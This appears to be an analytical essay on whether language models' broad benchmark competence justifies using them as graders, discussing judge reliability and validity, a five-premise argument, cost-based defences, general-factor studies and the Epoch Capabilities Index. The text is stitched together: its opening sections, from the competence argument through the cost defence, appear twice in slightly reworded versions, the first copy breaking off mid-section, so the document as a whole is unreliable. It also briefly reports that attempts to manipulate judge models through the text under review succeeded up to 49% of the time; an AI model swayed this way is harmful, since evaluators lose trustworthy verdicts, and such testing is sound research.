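# Whether broad task competence of language models supports their use as evaluators

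## The argument from competence to grading

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, such as answers, essays and computer code. Researchers compare these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the results. An ordinary script can do the scoring when every question has one right answer in a fixed format. Much of what people ask these models to do has no such answer, and reading thousands of free-form responses by hand is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use another language model to grade them. This practice is usually called LLM-as-a-judge, and a judge is any language model asked to grade, score or compare outputs.

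In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks language models on an "Intelligence Index", replaced the three older models that judged three of its benchmarks with one newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. One of these benchmarks was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The company gave two reasons for the change: Luna was "a more capable modern model", and its verdicts had agreed well with human judgment when the company checked its graders. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the largest gain was 2.7 points. This is mildly reassuring about the ranking, though two judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

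Of the two reasons, agreement with people is evidence about grading, while "more capable" is a claim about what Luna can do in general. The evidence for such claims is mostly benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index, a weighted average over nine evaluations, as "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence". At least four of the nine use a language model for some of the grading, so the scores that make a model look fit to judge come partly from earlier model judges. The company is not unusual in reasoning this way. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Before You Judge* that researchers often pick judges by their test scores or leaderboard rank.

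### How a model grades

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result. In pointwise judging, there is one candidate, and the judge gives it a score or a pass. In pairwise judging, there are two, and the judge picks the better answer or declares a tie. With more candidates, the result is a ranking or a selection of the best few. Pairwise verdicts need a further step to produce a ranking. Artificial Analysis converts them into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one.

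How much a judge needs to know about the subject depends a good deal on whether it gets a reference answer to compare against. On HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, the judge is an "equality checker" that decides whether two answers are equivalent. For chemistry questions, someone who knows no chemistry could do a fair amount of that work. Without a reference answer, the judge has to determine for itself whether the chemistry is right.

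For longer work, evaluators often write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria an answer must meet. Artificial Analysis does this for AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of simulated multi-week business projects. The judge receives the task instructions, one rubric item and the submitted files, and must return a pass or a fail, with no partial credit. It never receives the source documents cited in the submission. It is therefore instructed to check that citations are present, specific and well-formed, and not to fail an item because it can't confirm what the source contains. This is sensible for a judge without the sources, but a submission could pass an item with a well-formed citation to a document that doesn't support the claim.

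### Scores and what they stand for

Performance is what a model did on a particular test under particular conditions, while capability is the lasting ability inferred from it. Educational testers have long kept the two apart. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026), a chapter in *Educational Measurement*, treats an observed score as only a proxy for knowledge or skill that nobody can observe directly. People who write about language models are often less careful. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticizes researchers for reporting benchmark results as if they were general capabilities, even though a model may have seen the test questions in training or the answer key may contain errors.

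*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests a stricter way to write capability claims, f|_A ≈ g, which means that model f has capability g over domain A if it behaves approximately as g would on the inputs in A. Specifying A is useful because it narrows "it can do algebra" to "it gives right answers to algebra problems of this sort", and anyone who wants to use the model outside A needs a further argument.

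A model's solving accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. Its grading accuracy is the share of its verdicts on other answers that are correct. Whether solving accuracy predicts grading accuracy is an empirical question.

Reliability is how far repeated measurement gives the same result, whether or not the result is right. *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) lists three ways to repeat a measurement: on another occasion, with another edition of the test, or with another rater. Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is said to measure, for a stated use. The stated use matters because evidence that a judge's marks are good for ranking systems doesn't show that they are good for deciding whether one answer is safe to show a patient.

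An examiner who marks history essays by length, giving one mark per hundred words, would give the same essays the same marks a month later. His marking is perfectly reliable, but it doesn't measure how good the history is. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that random error damages reliability, while systematic error damages validity. Marking the essays again would reveal only random error.

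*Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 models and 541,000 verdicts, reports that language model judges with high test-retest reliability often had a severe position bias, meaning they favored an answer because of its place in the prompt. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had built the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge was wrong on only 4.72% of items, but almost all of its errors were acceptances of absent items. It accepted 10.4% of the items that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. A pass mark set on those scores would let too many answers through.

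In the same experiment, Zhu computed KR-20, a standard measure of how consistent a test's items are with one another. It was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts, almost the same as the 0.5231 on perfect verdicts, because the coefficient depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, changing only the spread of the answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. The 0.52 therefore mostly reflects the set of answers rather than the judge's reliability.

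### The argument in five premises

The defence of capable models as judges usually appears as a sentence or two in an introduction. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. High scores on many tasks show general ability.
2. Whoever can do a task can judge attempts at it.
3. The judge applies that ability impartially and by the stated rules.
4. Tests against human graders confirm this.
5. A judge that passes such tests is accurate enough for the use made of it.

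If all five premises hold, an evaluator may rely on the model's verdicts. The closest published version of this argument is probably in Chehbouni and colleagues, who criticise it. They find four assumptions in the literature: that models can stand in for human judgment, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cost-effective. The second assumption combines several of the premises above, which need separating because different evidence bears on each. For premise 2, they quote the machine translation researchers Kocmi and Federmann, who reasoned that if a model can translate, "it may be able to differentiate good from bad translations". The "may" is warranted, but later work tends to omit it. For example, one sentence in the survey by Li and colleagues goes from the "strong capability" of language models, given a well-designed pipeline, to "human-like judgment".

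Premise 4 is an observation of how often the judge agrees with people who grade the same answers, perhaps measured with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance. Premise 5 is the claim that this much agreement is enough.

Each of the five premises can be false while the other four are true, so evidence for one does not establish the others. Some invented cases illustrate this.

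If a developer trains a model on the published questions and answers of thirty benchmarks, and it scores 95% on all of them but would score 40% on fresh questions, premise 1 is false. The model could still be good enough to mark a school's spelling quiz if it spells well, marks evenly and agrees with the teachers, because the task requires nothing more.

On premise 2, suppose a model has real and broad ability and solves nearly any school algebra problem by setting up equations, but can't follow a pupil who reaches the answer with a diagram. It can do the task without being able to judge every attempt at it. At a school that teaches only equations, its verdicts would match the teachers' and serve well, so nobody would notice this limitation.

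Premise 3 can fail over a minor departure from the instructions. A judge told to ignore spelling in a set of history essays might still take off half a mark out of twenty for bad spelling. Its marks could nevertheless track the teachers' marks closely enough for a school that only wants to know which pupils have fallen far behind.

Now suppose a pharmacy college compares an able and even-handed judge with experienced pharmacists on twenty answers, and by bad luck nearly all of them are borderline cases on which the pharmacists disagree among themselves. Agreement is poor, so premise 4 is false, even though the judge would do very well on the ordinary answers that the college wants graded. The case doesn't refute premise 5, because a judge that passed such a hard test would be good enough.

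Premise 5 alone fails when the job is harder than the test. Suppose a hospital wants to find the ten dangerous answers among 10,000 that a medical chatbot has given. Its judge is able and impartial, and 95% of its verdicts are right when checked against those of doctors. If it errs equally often on safe and dangerous answers, it will flag nine or ten of the dangerous ones along with about 500 safe ones, so fewer than one in fifty flagged answers will be dangerous. The same judge could be adequate for telling a good chatbot from a bad one.

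### The defence from cost

In the first three cases, the marks were fine even though a premise was false. That suggests a weaker defence, that a judge need not be generally competent, or even good at the task it grades, so long as it costs less than people and grades well enough. I suspect many practitioners hold this view when pressed.

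## The argument from competence to grading

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, such as answers, essays and computer code. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the results. An ordinary script can do the scoring when every question has one right answer in a fixed format. But much of what people want from these models is free-form text, and reading thousands of free-form answers by hand is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use another language model to grade them. This practice is usually called LLM-as-a-judge, and a judge is any language model asked to grade, score or compare outputs.

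In August 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models and ranks them on an "Intelligence Index", replaced three older judge models with a newer one, GPT-5.6 Luna (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The change affected three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The company said it chose Luna because it was "a more capable modern model" and because its verdicts had agreed well with human judgment when the company checked its graders. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the largest gain was 2.7 points. This is mildly reassuring about the ranking, though judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

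Agreement with people is evidence about grading, whereas "more capable" is a claim about what Luna can do in general, and such claims rest mostly on benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index, a weighted average over nine evaluations, as "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence". At least four of those nine use a language model for some of the grading, so the scores that make a model look fit to judge come partly from earlier judges. Like the company, researchers often look at capability, and *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that they often pick judges by test scores or leaderboard rank.

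### How a model grades

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, define judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result. With one candidate, judging is pointwise, and the judge returns a score or a pass. With two, it is pairwise, and the judge picks the better answer or declares a tie. With more, the result is a ranking or a selection of the best few. Pairwise verdicts need a further step before they can rank whole models. Artificial Analysis converts them into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one.

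How much subject knowledge a judge needs depends a good deal on whether the evaluator gives it a reference answer to compare against. On HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, the judge is an "equality checker" that decides whether two answers are equivalent. Someone who knows little chemistry could do a fair amount of that work. Without a reference answer, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge to tell whether the chemistry is right.

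For longer work, evaluators often write a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer has to meet. Artificial Analysis does this for AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of simulated multi-week business projects. The judge receives the task instructions, one rubric item and the submitted files, and must return a pass or a fail. It never receives the source documents that the submission cites. Artificial Analysis therefore instructs it to check that citations are present, specific and well-formed, and not to fail an item merely because it can't open the source. This is sensible for a judge without the sources, but the judge could accept a well-formed citation to a document that doesn't support the claim.

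### Scores and what they stand for

Performance is what a model did on a particular test under particular conditions, while capability is the lasting ability that someone infers from it. Educational testers have long distinguished the two. The textbook chapter *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026), for example, treats an observed score as a proxy for knowledge or skill that nobody can observe directly. People who write about language models are often less careful. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticizes researchers for reporting benchmark results as if they were general capabilities, even though a model may have seen the test questions in training or the answer key may contain errors.

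*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a stricter notation, f|_A ≈ g, which means that model f has capability g over domain A. Specifying A is useful because it changes "it can do algebra" to "it gives right answers to algebra problems of this sort". Anyone who wants to use the model outside A then has to supply a further argument.

A model's solving accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly, and its grading accuracy is the share of its verdicts on other answers that are correct. Whether high solving accuracy predicts high grading accuracy is an empirical question.

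Reliability is how far repeated measurement gives the same result, whether or not the result is right. According to *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018), a measurement can be repeated by testing on another occasion, using another edition of the test, or bringing in another rater. Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what its users say it measures, for a stated use. The use matters because evidence that a judge's marks are good for ranking systems doesn't establish that they are good for deciding whether one answer is safe to show a patient.

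An examiner who marks history essays by length, one mark per hundred words, would give the same pile the same marks a month later. His marks would be reliable, but they wouldn't measure how good the history is. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that random error reduces reliability, while systematic error reduces validity. Repeating a measurement reveals only random error.

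*Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 models and 541,000 verdicts, reports that high test-retest reliability often hid a severe position bias, a preference for answers based on their place in the prompt. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had built the answers and so knew which items each one contained. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge was wrong on only 4.72% of items, but almost all of its errors were too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the items that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. A pass mark based on those scores would let too many answers through.

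The same experiment shows that a low reliability coefficient does not necessarily mean a poor judge. Zhu computed KR-20, a standard measure of how consistent the items on a test are with one another, and got 0.5223 from the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 from perfect ones. The two figures are almost the same because KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, changing the spread of the answers alone moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. The judge's score of 0.52 therefore mostly reflects the set of answers it graded.

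### The argument in five premises

The defence of capable models as judges usually takes up a sentence or two in an introduction. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. High scores on many tasks show general ability.
2. Whoever can do a task can judge attempts at it.
3. The judge applies that ability impartially and by the stated rules.
4. Tests against human graders confirm this.
5. A judge that passes such tests is accurate enough for the use that people make of it.

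If all five premises hold, an evaluator may rely on the verdicts. Chehbouni and colleagues probably give the closest published version of this argument, which they set out in order to criticise. They find four assumptions in the literature: that models can stand in for human judgment, are capable evaluators, scale, and are cost-effective. "Capable evaluators" combines several of the premises above, which need separating because different evidence bears on each. For premise 2, they quote Kocmi and Federmann, who reasoned that if a model can translate, "it may be able to differentiate good from bad translations". Kocmi and Federmann rightly hedge with "may", but the hedge tends to be dropped later. The survey by Li and colleagues goes from the "strong capability" of language models, given a well-designed pipeline, to "human-like judgment" within one sentence.

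Premise 4 is an observation of how often the judge and people agree when they grade the same answers. Researchers might measure this with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Premise 5 is that this level of agreement is sufficient.

Each premise can be false while the other four are true, so evidence for one does not establish the others. Some invented cases illustrate this.

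In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a model on the published questions and answers of thirty benchmarks. The model scores 95% on all of them but would score 40% on new questions, so premise 1 is false. A school uses this model to mark a spelling quiz. It spells well, marks consistently and agrees with the teachers, which is all the task requires.

For premise 2, suppose a model has real and broad ability in algebra and solves nearly any school problem by setting up equations, but can't follow a pupil who reaches the answer with a diagram. The model can do the task without being able to judge every attempt at it. At a school that teaches only equations, nobody would notice this limitation, because the model's verdicts would match the teachers' and serve the school perfectly well.

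Premise 3 can fail when the judge disobeys a minor instruction. For example, a judge might be told to ignore spelling in a set of history essays but take off half a mark out of twenty for bad spelling. Its marks still track the teachers' closely, which is enough for a school that only wants to know which pupils have fallen far behind.

Now suppose that a pharmacy college tests an able and even-handed judge by comparing its grades with those of experienced pharmacists on twenty answers. Nearly all of the answers happen to be borderline cases on which the pharmacists disagree among themselves. The judge agrees poorly with the pharmacists, so premise 4 is false, even though the judge would do very well on the ordinary answers that the college wants graded. Premise 5 still holds, because a judge that passed such a hard test would be good enough.

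Premise 5 alone fails when the job is harder than the test. For example, a hospital might want to find the ten dangerous answers among 10,000 from a medical chatbot. Its judge is able and impartial, and matched doctors on 95% of test verdicts. If the judge errs equally often on safe and dangerous answers, it will flag nine or ten of the dangerous ones and about 500 safe ones, so fewer than one in fifty flagged answers will be dangerous. The same judge could still be adequate for telling a good chatbot from a bad one.

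### The defence from cost

The spelling quiz, the algebra and the history essays were all graded reasonably well, even though one of the premises was false in each case. This allows a weaker defence, which many practitioners would probably fall back on, that a judge doesn't have to be generally competent, or even good at the task, as long as it costs less than people and is good enough for its intended use. This defence relies on premises 4 and 5 but not on 1 and 2, and partiality matters to it only if the resulting errors are large enough to make the judge unsuitable for that use.

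Some evaluators already choose judges more or less by how well they grade. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, had people blindly compare the grading of ten mostly small, fast models on the questions where the models disagreed most. When two models graded about equally well, it chose the cheaper one. GPT-5 mini looked best overall, but on one benchmark the human graders widely preferred the smaller GPT-5 nano, a result that a ranking by general ability would be unlikely to predict. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, also chose its judge by grading performance, apparently without considering price. Three legal experts marked a sample of answers, and the candidate whose scores correlated best with theirs became the judge.

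*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 quick "System-1" judges, which give a verdict without reasoning at length first. When given a reference answer, the strongest nearly matched a reasoning judge on correctness at about one-sixteenth of the cost. But accuracy on a benchmark for judges varied by 18 points across the 14, and attempts to manipulate them through the text under review succeeded between 0% and 49% of the time. Leaderboards were useful for shortlisting judges but gave no information about how easily they could be manipulated. Finding that one judge is cheap and good enough for one use therefore doesn't establish the same for other judges or uses.

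How good is good enough, given the price? Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the question into a statistical procedure. At least three people and the model label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. The procedure sets aside one person at a time and asks, item by item, whether the model or that person comes closer to the labels of the others. Ties count for both. The model wins against that person if

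p(model) > p(person) − ε

by more than chance would explain, where each p is the share of items on which that party did at least as well as the other. A model that wins against at least half the people may replace them.

The ε is how far the model may score below the person and still pass, an allowance made because the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose the model scores 0.70 and the person 0.85. If the person is an expert, the model needs 0.65 and passes, given enough items; if the person is a crowd worker, it needs 0.75 and fails. The model therefore gets the largest allowance where human labour is most expensive, which is often where mistakes are most serious. Calderon and colleagues say that the choice of ε should also reflect how serious mistakes would be, and that any value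 is acceptable if the researcher can justify it. With ε below 0.05, the four models in their analysis failed on every dataset but one, and with ε above 0.3 they passed almost everywhere.

Model grading also has drawbacks that the price per verdict doesn't reflect. Chehbouni and colleagues compare the enthusiasm for cheap judges with the early enthusiasm for Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where data quality later declined despite attention checks and screening. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of evaluation bodies from ten governments and regions, warns in its *Best Practice* (2026) guidance that automatic grading can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine scores easily over what they meant to measure.

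Under that guidance, evaluators check a judge against human judgments on a representative sample, which puts premise 4 into practice. But results from one sample may not carry over to other domains. Calderon and colleagues want a separate test in each domain, though they concede that with hundreds of domains it may be impractical to find three annotators for every one. An evaluator who has no human grades for a new task can't appeal to premise 4 for that task, and the obvious remaining argument is that the model is very capable.

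## How scores on many tasks are read as general ability

In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, recounts that they had GPT-4 solve novel problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, and that they explicitly claimed a form of general intelligence for such models. The argument relies on both novelty and range, because a model can't solve a new problem simply by repeating an answer from its training text, and a knack for one field can't explain success in many. Bubeck and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge answers, so they were already using the model as a judge in the paper in which they claimed it had general ability.

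A model's success on a set of tasks gives little reason to expect success on an untested one, and many models used as evaluators have not been tested on grading. Evidence that abilities are correlated across models would help, because a model that does well on some tasks would then probably do well on others. This evidence has to come from the scores of many models on many tests, since the claim is about how models differ from one another.

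### The general factor

Psychologists have been studying the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. People with good verbal skills, for example, also tend to have good spatial skills. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and Spearman put it down to a single variable, general intelligence or *g*. In its simplest form, the statistical model for each test is

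score = loading × general factor + remainder

The score and the general factor are both measured in standard deviations from the average test-taker. Each test has a fixed loading, which is the correlation between its scores and the general factor. The remainder is everything else that affects the score, including measurement error and any ability that only this test needs.

Squaring the loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for. A loading of 0.81 gives 0.81² ≈ 0.66, which leaves about 34% for the remainder. Suppose one model is a standard deviation above another on the general factor. If the remainders are independent and follow a bell curve, the weaker model will still get the higher score on that test about one time in six. With a loading of 0.64, it will do so more than one time in four, and with 0.96, less than one time in a hundred.

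*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analyses the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and scores, and removed near-copies because these might have inflated the correlations. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor, which captures what the tests have in common, accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

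This is a strong result, but Ilić and Gignac reached it only after their predicted model failed. That model had four narrower abilities beneath the general one, and it produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with a single factor also fitted badly. The model that fitted had a general factor, a weaker factor for reading and knowledge together, and extra correlations within three pairs of tests.

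The battery was also narrow. Nine of the 12 tests come from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and Ilić and Gignac accept that the similarity between tests may have inflated the factor somewhat. Oddly, the lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics subtest. The reason is unclear, but the sets have only 51 and 41 questions, and short tests give noisy scores.

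A general factor also describes differences between models, so it doesn't show that any of them is good. If three models scored 2%, 4% and 6% on every test, one factor would account for all of the variance, even though all three would do badly on every test. Judging whether a model is able still requires looking at how well it does.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, repeated this analysis with 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks, using scores from Artificial Analysis. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. They take this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks. If all ten measure much the same thing, high scores across them are weaker evidence of broad ability than they seem.

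They then gave ten models three psychological tests designed for people and adapted for language models. The models' average scores on these tests correlated 0.86 with their average scores on general benchmarks. One of the three was Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the picture version correlated only 0.09 with the general average, though with at most ten models, the true correlation could be a good deal higher. Still, a factor that accounts for scores on ten benchmarks evidently need not account for scores on a new test, and the risk is that it won't account for performance at grading either.

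### Whether the factor is lasting

Language models change much faster than people, so a factor that fits last year's models might not fit this year's. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although more than half of the possible scores are missing. For the 19 models with complete scores on five core tests, one component accounted for 90% of the variance. This figure isn't directly comparable with 66% or 75%, because Krakauer used principal component analysis, which doesn't separate out measurement error and tends to give higher shares.

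Some of that 90% reflects progress over time. Later models generally score higher than earlier ones on all tests, which would by itself make any two tests correlate. Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each of the five tests. When Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend from each test, the share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between tests stayed positive. So models that are unusually good at one thing for their release date also tend to be unusually good at others.

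The "fall" in the paper's title refers to a smaller analysis of four tests, split by period. One component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer connects the drop with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but concedes that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. When Krakauer instead added models one by one to a cumulative sample, the share never dropped below 90% and ended at 93%. Models from a single short period also differ less in overall ability, so a general factor will tend to account for less of the variance among them even if the factor has not changed.

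Krakauer's other evidence of specialisation is that seven of the ten correlations between the five tests turned negative, with a mean of −0.24, after the general component was subtracted. The subtraction nearly guarantees this apparent trade-off. The five tests have almost equal weights in the component, so each model's five remainders must sum to roughly zero. If the remainders are about equally large, their average correlation has to be about −0.25, whatever the models are like.

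Within that average, scores on competition mathematics still correlated with scores on graduate-level science questions (+0.59), and scores on school arithmetic correlated with scores on writing short programs (+0.53). These pairs may reflect two narrower abilities, one for hard reasoning and one for carrying out routine steps. A judge might need either, depending on what it grades.

### Size as a rival explanation

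Larger models tend to do better on nearly all tasks. Among Ilić and Gignac's models, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) correlated 0.54 with the general factor. Burnell and colleagues had earlier found three correlated factors across 29 models, the largest of which correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Ryan Kearns discusses both results in the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* and argues that the general factor may be mostly a stand-in for size.

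Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. The logarithm of model size explained 47% of the variation in that factor.

Kearns' alternative, the structured capabilities model, differs from ordinary factor analysis in two ways. First, it puts size into the model explicitly, upstream of ability:

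capability = weight × log(parameters) + remainder

Each test score then depends on several such capabilities, weighted by loadings, plus a further error term for the test. This lets model size influence a capability without being identical to it. Second, Kearns replaces the straight line between capability and score with an S-shaped curve from the guessing rate to 100%. On a question with two options, the guessing rate is 50%, and a rise from 55% to 60% reflects about twice as large a gain in capability as a rise from 75% to 80%.

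With both changes, the dominant factor disappeared. Three sizeable factors replaced it, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first covers tasks such as counting and simple parsing, the second reasoning and semantic intuition, and the third tasks with many steps to keep track of. Kearns concludes that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is best explained as a proxy for size.

The results in the thesis support a somewhat weaker conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve did more than the adjustment for size to break up the dominant factor. Removing the effect of size from each subtask lowered the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about the level psychologists find in people. Three factors that all rise with size could also still have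 something general in common, and theories of human intelligence often put a general factor above several broad ones.

Kearns also predicted the top scores on a subtask left out of the model fitting. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for a method that used principal components, and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between 1.16 and 1.47 was not statistically significant. The much larger error for size alone suggests that the other tests provide a lot of information that parameter counts don't. But two standard criteria that weigh fit against complexity favoured including size, so it probably belongs in the model. Overall, size seems to explain a large part of the general factor but leave much of it unexplained.

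This dispute may matter less than it seems to for someone choosing a judge. Whether the factor behind a high general score is mostly model size or something more, they still need evidence that it helps with grading.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index merges tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index is probably the most prominent attempt to turn the general factor into a published number. It is published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, and combines 41 benchmarks. An ordinary average wouldn't work, because models from different years have taken different tests, and the older tests have become too easy to separate the best models. The index instead links tests through models that have taken more than one. If models A and B have both taken one test, and B and C have both taken another, B's results allow a comparison between A and C.

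*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes the approach as similar in spirit to item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. For model *m* and benchmark *b*, the formula in Epoch AI's methodology is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes.

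| Capability of the model | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, without using the models' release dates or sizes. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling give little information about a model's capability. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, and publishes a range of plausible values for each of the other models.

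Because of this stretching, Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and offers a chart that converts it back into benchmark scores. The conversion is useful because the same index gap can correspond to different score gaps on different benchmarks. If one model is five points ahead of another, and the lower model scores 50% on some benchmark, the higher one should score about 60% if the benchmark has WeirdML's slope and about 74% if it has ARC-AGI's.

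The formula gives each model a single C, so it assumes one general ability, and the index can't be evidence that there is one. Any model with enough scores gets a single value, however uneven its profile. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, which show some of this unevenness. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall values of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's mathematics value is 170, a record when Lee wrote, but its software engineering value is 164, below Fable 5.1's 167. Someone who used the overall index to choose a judge for computer code would pick Astra, even though Fable 5.1 scores higher in software engineering.

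The scores also change as Epoch AI adds results and refits the index. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166, the same score as Fable 5.1, which Lee had listed at 164. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first. A gap of one or two points is therefore a poor reason to prefer one judge to another.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which now top the index. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. This is compatible with the index, which ranks models against each other and doesn't specify what score would be good enough to do a job there.

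### Breadth and general intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that does well on this many tasks has general intelligence. They start from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a human in written conversation, and argue that today's systems would have satisfied him. These systems can do many of the clever things people do, and the best of them aren't confined to one kind of problem. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems "that are generally intelligent".

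*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post in reply, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and suggests that the real problem is the question itself. The slip matters because people use these phrases for different things. Someone who says that a system has general intelligence may only mean that it can do many kinds of task. AGI usually also implies a level of ability, most often the human level. Psychologists who study test scores use "general intelligence" to mean that abilities correlate across a population. In that sense, a population of weak models could have general intelligence, but a single model could not, however capable it was, because a correlation needs more than one test-taker.

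The AI researcher François Chollet objected in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. Because of a similar worry, Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement. They cite IBM's Watson, a computer that beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that Watson had been built for that quiz and would probably do badly on tests of reasoning. He proposed giving computers new intelligence tests that nobody had prepared them for. Language models are far less specialised than Watson was, but their developers know the popular benchmarks, and some of the questions may have leaked into the training text.

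The distinction between skill and intelligence matters for choosing a judge mainly when the work to be graded is of a new kind, so that training can't have covered how to mark it. A model that has learned to mark school algebra from thousands of marked scripts could be an excellent judge of school algebra, whether or not anyone would call it intelligent. Even for new kinds of work, accepting everything in the *Nature* comment wouldn't establish that a model is a good judge, because plenty of generally intelligent people mark badly.

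### Whether judging belongs to the same factor

The argument from competence requires grading accuracy to rise with the general factor, as scores in mathematics and reading do. This is a more specific claim than that models have general intelligence. Researchers can check it directly by including tests of judging in the factor analysis and looking at their loadings on the general factor.

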